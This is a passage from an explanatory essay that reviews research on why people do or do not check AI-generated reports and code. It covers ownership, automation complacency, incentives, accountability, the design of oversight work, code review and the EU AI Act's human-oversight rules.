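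Cassee and colleagues also quote a programmer with 19 years of experience who said he gave up coding agents because they made him "care significantly less about things the AI generated". His remark is very close to the claim about ownership and checking, but his response was to stop using agents rather than to keep using them and skim the results.

### People are harder on other people's arguments

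There is also evidence for the opposite, that people examine work more critically when they think it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by disguising people's own arguments as other people's.

The researchers gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. The participants then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer alongside an answer and explanation from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly switched the two, presenting each person's real answer and explanation as the other participant's and telling the person they had given a different answer.

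About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the switch, so the researchers set them aside. Among the rest, who had missed the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their bad arguments but only 41% of their good ones, so they were judging quality and not just being contrary. The share of correct answers on that problem rose from 41% to 62%. A second experiment added an earlier round of quick, intuitive answers, and 58% of those who missed the switch rejected their own argument.

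Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention. The worry is reasonable because anyone who changed nothing in the second round counted as having rejected the argument. But inattention should have led people to reject good and bad arguments equally often, and they didn't.

A more important limitation is that the switch changed two things at once. Participants thought that the argument came from someone else and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues expect people to evaluate an argument thoroughly mainly when they disagree with its conclusion, and superficially when they agree with it, whoever wrote it.

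Disowning the report might therefore help the analyst only if its recommendation surprises them. Suppose the analyst already thought that the client should enter the market, and the wrong revenue figure supports that view. With no disagreement to make them suspicious, they may check the agent's table no more carefully than one of their own. If the report advised against entering the market, they might go straight to page 19, though the IKEA effect might make them less suspicious if the report felt like theirs.

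### Caring more and doubting less

Ownership could therefore affect checking in two opposite ways. It may make an error matter more to the person, and it may also make them think an error is less likely. A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose a person checks a report when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance, in the person's estimate, that the report contains a serious error,
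- *q* is the chance that checking would catch it,
- *L* is the loss from an undetected error, counting only what the person cares about, and
- *c* is what checking costs the person in time and effort.

The left side is the expected benefit of checking. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model, with *L* and *c* in dollars.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
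| Little ownership | 2% | 0.6 | 500 | 6 | 10 | Skip |
| Ownership doubles the loss they care about | 2% | 0.6 | 1,000 | 12 | 10 | Check |
| Ownership also halves the error they expect | 1% | 0.6 | 1,000 | 6 | 10 | Skip |

In the last row, the person cares twice as much as in the first but behaves the same way. Moderate overconfidence is enough to cancel the benefit of caring. With *L* at 1,000, the person stops checking once their estimate of *p* falls below about 1.7%. The theory that ownership makes people care can't predict whether they will check more, because that also depends on how much ownership reassures them, so only an experiment can settle the question.

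The model also implies that ownership affects whether the analyst checks only when the benefit of checking is close to the effort it takes. If losing the client would ruin the analyst's career, *L* might be 5,000. The benefit of checking would then be 60, and the analyst would check the report whether or not it felt like theirs. If the analyst has 200 routine reports to approve and cares little about any of them, *L* is tiny, and doubling it would not lead the analyst to check.

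Skipping the check can make sense for the analyst but be bad for the client, because the analyst feels only part of the client's loss. If the client stands to lose $50,000, checking is worth $600 to the client and costs $10. Ownership can give the analyst more reason to check, and so can professional duty, a bonus or fear of a call from the client.

Ownership might change the other two terms as well. An analyst who knows the report well is more likely to recognize a wrong figure, which raises *q*, and may find it less tedious to read work they care about, which lowers *c*. But people easily miss mistakes in their own writing because they know what they meant to say. The model also leaves out the possibility that a person will "correct" something that was right.

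### When the tool is usually right

The most obvious reason to expect few errors from a tool is that it makes few. If an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the smallest loss that would make checking worthwhile doubles from about $830 to about $1,670. An analyst could therefore love the report as much as before and still reasonably decide that the tables are probably fine.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken a mathematics test, so each had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was, and all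 the recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time and effort on the applications than those with the 75% AI. They were also more likely to follow the recommendation automatically, and their decisions were less accurate. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model of effort. The recruiter uses the AI's signal to estimate how likely a candidate is to be good, and examines the application only if there is enough doubt to justify the effort. If a correct decision is worth ten times the effort of a careful look, the recruiter looks carefully only when the estimate is between 10% and 90%. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter examines fewer applications and can miss the AI's remaining mistakes.

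But the effect on accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as 72.3% correct without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the one-point difference would hold up in a new experiment, but has more confidence in the results on time and effort. The instructions gave the better AI a higher percentage and also described it in warmer language, so it isn't clear which of these made the recruiters less careful.

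Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it, but they overrode enough good recommendations to lower their accuracy to about 74%. Dell'Acqua assumes in the model that careful checking always gives the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. More effort doesn't necessarily make checking better, especially when the person is less accurate than the tool.

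The experiment didn't measure ownership. If it had, the recruiters with the better AI might well have reported less of it, because they contributed less to the decisions. Ownership and effort would then have fallen together, even though the AI's accuracy caused both declines. Similarly, an observer in the analyst's office who noticed that people skim the reports they feel least attached to could wrongly conclude that the lack of attachment causes the skimming.

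### Missing errors without trusting the machine

Automation complacency involves attention as well as trust, which is a belief about how often an accurate tool is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

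An experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, suggests that people can stop watching a machine closely even if they don't think it is very reliable. Eighty students did a simplified flight task on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response, but it gave no alert for six of the 100 events.

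Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid told students to do something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

These students underestimated the aid. They thought it alerted them to about 81% of events, but it alerted them to 94%. In the model's terms, their estimate of *p* was too high, which should have made them check more. The students with the aid also said they had tried as hard as the others and found the task just as difficult. If people can miss many more errors without noticing any drop in effort, poor checking doesn't have to start with a loss of motivation.

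Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped on the events it detected. An employer who looked only at the total would miss the new kind of error.

The comparison with the analyst is inexact because the students had to notice brief events while doing something else, whereas the analyst can reread page 19 at any time. But an analyst with three other reports open and a summary that looks complete may be in a similar position. If so, reducing the competing work would help more than making the report feel personal.

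### Paying people to rely less on AI

The model treats payment and ownership in the same way, because both can raise the loss a person cares about. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that ordinary payment can also encourage people to rely on AI too much. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own, and accepts when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − λ/(γ + β)

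Here *P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that each is right, λ measures the effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a person would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. If the effort is 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the person accepts any AI that is right at least 80% of the time, including this one, even though they know they would be right more often on their own.

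The researchers tested a remedy with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked the answer out themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked the answer out themselves and the AI was unsure.

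| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct where people do better than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly changed behavior, although nothing had made the images feel more like the participants' own. But paying for independent work on every image didn't improve accuracy. Some participants opted to work independently but then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Several described doing this, though it is hard to say exactly how often it happened because an honest answer can also match the AI's.

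The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to the images where people had something to add. But overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and participants completed fewer images and found the work more demanding. If a firm paid the analyst to spend an hour on every report, the analyst would probably do so. But the firm would be more likely to catch the error on page 19 if it paid for checking the figures that the recommendation depends on.

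Other research is mixed. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI and found only 12 that discussed the impact of incentives. One study in the review found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI. Another found that the amount at stake did not affect how much laypeople trusted a model, within the limited range it tested. The tasks and measures differed, so both results could be right. Holstein and colleagues' participants judged single images, which is much easier than finding one bad number in a long report from a language model. Still, making the stakes more obvious also increased checking in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

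Seeing whether colleagues check AI output might also affect how much people check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a population in which people could see others using AI output without checking it, and only 4% of the output got checked. Making checks easier raised this to 12%. Making other people's checking visible instead led nearly everyone to check, as long as the effect was strong enough to pass a tipping point. The simulated people copied each other by design, so this is only a hypothesis about real offices. It is a reasonable one, since the analyst's colleagues see the finished reports but rarely see anyone open the sources.

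### Imposed and accepted accountability

An employer can also give people more reason to be careful by making them explain their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites this study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that surprisingly little research exists on the question.

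The same three researchers and Susan Heers got a different result with professional pilots in *Automation Bias*. The pilots flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them more accountable than others had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they performed and how they used the automation were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

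A natural explanation from SDT is that pressure from the experimenters was external regulation, while the pilots who checked more had made the duty their own. The study is the best evidence that an internalized sense of responsibility goes with better checking. It also suggests that people can check carefully without feeling that they own the product, because pilots have no particular reason to feel that an automated fuel calculation is theirs.

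The result is still only a correlation found after the experiment, and the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to feel accountable. Careful pilots may have checked more and then called themselves accountable because they knew they had been careful. Pilots also tended to remember seeing instrument readings that hadn't been there, which is another reason to be cautious about the students' reports of how much code they had read.

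Imposed accountability may have helped in one study and not the other because professional pilots already know that lives and careers depend on their decisions, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability. In the model, their *L* was probably high enough already. Imposed accountability could have more effect on a junior analyst whose work nobody ever questions.

More accountability isn't always better, either. A review by Lerner and Tetlock (2003) set out to predict when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes judgment worse. With AI, it could backfire if a manager asks analysts to justify every departure from the agent's recommendation, because the safest choice is then to agree with the agent. If the manager instead asks where the figures came from, the analysts have a reason to open the competitor's accounts.

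### What each account predicts

To test the last link, researchers could ask each analyst to choose the outline for a market report. A week later, they would give everyone the same AI-written report with planted errors. They would tell a random half that it followed their own outline, and the rest that it followed a colleague's.

The researchers could then confirm that the groups differed in how much ownership they felt, and count the errors each group caught. Analysts who thought the outline was theirs should catch more errors if the claim is right, and fewer if people mainly go easy on their own work. Before the checking starts, the researchers should also ask the analysts how many errors they expect and how much a missed error would bother them. Otherwise, two real effects could cancel out and look like no effect.

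The table shows how much checking each account predicts when only one thing changes. Experiments have varied accuracy, incentives and accountability, at least in tasks simpler than the analyst's. Only the first column of predictions still needs a direct test.

| Account | The work feels more like one's own | The AI is known to be more accurate | Catching errors earns a reward | Someone will ask for an explanation |
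|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership makes people care | More | No change | Little lasting change | Little change, unless people accept the duty as their own |
| People go easy on their own work | Less | No change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Automation complacency | No change | Less | Little change while other tasks compete for attention | Little change while other tasks compete for attention |
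| Trust in an accurate tool | No change | Less | Little change, because people expect to find nothing | Little change, because people expect to find nothing |
| Cost against benefit | More if people care more, less if they also expect fewer errors | Less | More | More, if a missed error would come to light |

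## Reviewing AI output as a job

A firm could have a third party review the analyst's report. This reviewer lost nothing when the analyst delegated the work, but SDT still applies to them because reviewing is also work that can meet or fail to meet people's psychological needs. A reviewer whose needs go unmet may lose motivation and miss the error on page 19, as the analyst did.

### What reviewers need to catch errors

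In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that a person can oversee an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarize them:

- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the system and the situation to recognize a risk and reduce it.
- *Causal power.* They have the means to intervene.
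- *Self-control.* They are in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- *Fitting intentions.* They are motivated to do the job properly.

Of the four conditions, motivation mainly affects fitting intentions. It may also affect self-control, since it is hard to stay attentive during a boring task. But if all four are necessary, motivation can't make up for a missing one. A keen reviewer who can't open the competitor's accounts probably won't notice that the revenue figure is wrong. One who notices but has no authority to hold back the report can't protect the client.

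In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that poorly motivated overseers may fail to notice signs of a problem. Those who do notice may still not act, because their willingness to intervene depends partly on how responsible they feel. Employers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

Having more than one overseer doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. Similarly, the analyst might skim the market report because a colleague will review it, while the colleague assumes the analyst has already read it.

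### Five features of good oversight work

Faas and colleagues asked how to make oversight motivating as well as effective. They used the SMART model, in which the work-design researchers Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight describe five features of good work. The table shows how each feature applies to reviewing and which need in SDT is closest to it.

| Feature | What it means for a reviewer | Nearest need |
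|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work uses varied skills and feels meaningful | No direct match |
| Mastery | They understand the AI and their own role, and get feedback | Competence |
| Autonomous | They can decide when and how to review | Autonomy |
| Relational | They have a connection with other reviewers and the people affected | Relatedness |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and their role is distinct from the AI's | No direct match |

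SDT describes what people need and what happens when they get it, while SMART describes which features of a job can meet those needs. SMART also covers problems that SDT's three needs leave out. For example, a reviewer could feel free, capable and close to their colleagues but still have more reports than anyone could read. The two ideas of autonomy match only approximately, because SMART's refers to control over timing and methods rather than willingness.

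Faas and colleagues applied the model to oversight in workshops with twelve psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and many had felt frustrated, bored or useless. When they designed their own software for the task, two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade because they wanted to oversee the AI without going back to grading.

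The workshops also suggest that reviewers can find work rewarding without checking effectively. Some participants considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade, though nothing suggests that the AI's errors would be there. Another participant looked for students whom the AI might have failed unjustly, and had a better experience than others in the group, one of whom had looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. But a reviewer who looks only for grades that are too harsh will miss those that are too generous. Giving reviewers a purpose they care about may therefore motivate them more but make their checking less balanced. Faas and colleagues collected opinions and paper designs but didn't count the errors people found, so the workshops can't show how large this problem is.

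### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

The best evidence on how these features work in a real job comes from Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI assistant for their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymized student conversations with the assistant every week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

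The tutors had few complaints about autonomy, because they could largely decide how to review. They also found the workload manageable. But the work offered too little stimulation, mastery and relatedness. Tutors called it boring, tedious and "like a chore". They didn't know whether their comments helped, and they felt cut off from the students. One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students, not to oversee an AI.

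In week 9, the researchers made six changes to the software, which the tutors used for about three weeks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors liked focusing on the more interesting ones, but still found the work repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created "a sense of community" |
| An inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
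| A way to save conversations for later | It drew little discussion, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors valued seeing an effect and wanted continuous updates |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery higher than before. All but one, however, rated their relatedness the same or lower, even though several praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors more aware of how little contact the task had offered. The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so the ratings could also have changed for other reasons, such as the approaching end of the semester.

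All the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and they were largely right. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once. In Sterz's terms, the tutors lacked causal power. Their low motivation may have been a reasonable response to this, and better software could hardly have fixed it. The researchers similarly conclude that an interface can't give reviewers a sense of impact if nothing connects their interventions to the system and the people it affects.

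The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One realized that they had seen something as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that whoever is in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave, because otherwise whichever tutor reads the conversation will decide. A reviewer of the market report would find it easier to judge the revenue figure, which is either from the right year or not, but might have the tutors' problem when judging whether the recommendation is too bold.

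Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether the tutors caught more bad answers after the changes, which would have been hard without an agreed standard. The study therefore shows that reviewing can leave people's needs unmet, but not that meeting those needs improves checking.

The study also provides little direct evidence about SDT's three needs. A separate questionnaire on autonomy, competence and relatedness showed no clear change over the semester, but its items were about life in general, such as whether people felt free to decide how to live. Reviewing a few conversations a week was unlikely to affect that. The tutors could also get a sense of competence and connection from their teaching, while someone who reviews AI output all day would depend much more on the reviewing for both.

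### Needs and accuracy in a drone experiment

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing whether overseers do better when the work meets their needs. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action that would prevent a crash. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI left one, two, four or all six available, depending on the group. The correct action was always available in the nine rounds the researchers scored.

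People with only one available action made the most accurate decisions, because they couldn't choose a wrong one. But they felt less autonomous than the other groups and generally found the work less meaningful, and these differences grew over the ten rounds. This design would be dangerous with a less reliable AI, since a person who can only approve the AI's choice can't correct it.

Among people with at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous made correct decisions more often, as SDT would predict. Accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale.

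Another possible explanation is that success raised the autonomy ratings. Participants learned whether they had saved the drone before they rated their autonomy. One of the two autonomy items was about whether they could decide independently how to prevent crashes, and people who had just prevented a crash had good reason to agree, so the item may partly have measured competence.

The results for meaning and motivation support the theory less well. People who found the work more important and meaningful took slightly longer to decide, as did people who had more fun, but neither group was more accurate. The result for importance and meaning seems to count against the idea that identified regulation improves checking. However, the extra time was only about a tenth of a second per point on the scale, and participants' livelihoods didn't depend on the simulated drone task. A sense of importance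 could still help a reviewer get through a thirty-page document.

The participants also chose actions themselves rather than looking for errors in finished work. So neither this experiment nor the field study tests whether a reviewer whose needs are met finds more errors in an AI-written report, which is the question that matters most to the firm.

### What code reviewers say about motivation

Software teams had third-party reviewers long before AI, because developers routinely check each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used developers' public discussions to build a theory of how AI affects this work. They sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label the opinions in them, and worked out by hand how the factors developers mentioned might affect one another.

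According to self-determination theory, one way AI-written code can lower reviewers' motivation is that nobody can explain why it is the way it is. A human author usually had a reason for each decision, which a reviewer can ask about, but with an agent's code the reviewer often has to work out the purpose before judging whether the code achieves it. One developer called reviewing 5,000 lines of such code after the fact "miserable".

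Having a lot of code to review also tires reviewers and leaves them less time to write code, which many of them prefer. SDT can explain both this loss of enjoyment and the frustration of judging work they can't understand.

But the theory also includes ways for review to get worse without any loss of motivation. Without a rationale, even a reviewer who is trying hard will find errors harder to spot, because they have no clear intention to check the code against. An overloaded reviewer may skim for lack of time. Polished code can make people less suspicious, much as a professional-looking report might. A note explaining where each figure came from could improve both the reviewer's motivation and their ability to find the error on page 19, so if the reviewer did better, the firm wouldn't know which had been the problem.

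Agarwal and colleagues also propose that careful review makes a team feel that it collectively owns the code. This fits ownership theory, in which getting to know something well is one way people come to feel it is theirs. Even a third-party reviewer, who starts with no feeling of ownership, might therefore develop one by reading the code closely.

The researchers present all of this as a theory to test. Their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, some promote a vendor's product, and some may themselves be AI-written. Their own data from GitHub, a site where developers share code, show how difficult a test would be. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the steady figure of about 14% for human-written changes. The drop may not reflect growing care, because the developer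 who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' code receives independent review more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as its author or as an independent reviewer.

### The burden of other people's AI output

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Of these, 78% reported having more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, and a major one for 26%.

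If anything, the respondents said they were stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked whether they would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. For a change meant to reorganize code without altering its behavior, 52% said they probably would if a human had written it, and only 20% if an AI had. The survey may exaggerate the difference, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation. People may also be stricter when answering a survey than when reviewing code at the end of a long day. Still, the result suggests that someone can care little about a piece of work and yet check it closely because they distrust it.

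The survey also found signs of a loss that fits under relatedness in SDT. Reviewing a colleague's code can teach them. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how communication had changed, 54 (28%) described a shift from mentoring toward more direct or checklist-like feedback. One said that reviews of AI code are "purely transactional". Another had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. These reviewers may be right to save the time, since a detailed lesson is wasted on someone who will only paste it into a prompt. But they also lose a part of the job that let them see they had helped someone.

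Reviewers sometimes do the checking that the delegator should have done. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analyzed 1,154 posts from developers' discussions of low-quality AI content. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another described a team of six reviewers who received 30 changes a day. Baltes and colleagues compare the problem to the overuse of a shared resource, because the person who submits the code saves time but uses up reviewers' attention.

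Baltes and colleagues searched for discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", so their sample includes many unhappy people and can't show how common these experiences are. But the complaints suggest a problem that more interesting review work wouldn't solve. A reviewer with five large changes to read each day may have too much to do, and may resent checking work that its sender never read. Some teams in the discussions refused changes of more than 500 lines or required people to review their own changes before asking anyone else. A similar rule at the analyst's firm might require analysts to trace the most important figures to their sources before sending a report for review.

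### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI systems embedded in products. The amendments mainly changed deadlines and kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital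 Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, concerns overseers' knowledge and power. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the risk of automation complacency (relying on the system too much), and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to Data Protection Report, a separate duty to help staff develop AI literacy already applies.

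None of these rules requires an employer to make oversight motivating. The law at least partly covers three of Sterz's conditions, but not fitting intentions. A company might therefore comply by appointing a trained overseer with a stop button, even if they find the work pointless. The requirement to support overseers might cover a reasonable workload or feedback on their decisions, but it doesn't mention either.

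The law can't make people care, and SDT suggests that a legal duty alone would motivate them only weakly, because they may follow it just to avoid trouble. But regulators could look at the conditions that affect motivation, such as how many cases an overseer handles and whether they learn what happened after they intervened. Faas and colleagues' field study cites a proposal to consider the features of oversight work when testing whether organizations comply.

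Article 14 won't apply to most office work. An ordinary market report isn't among the high-risk uses, so the Act's oversight rules wouldn't require the firm to appoint a reviewer. The firm would have to decide for itself whether anyone checks the report, how much time they get, and whether they are told when an error they caught saved the client from a bad decision.
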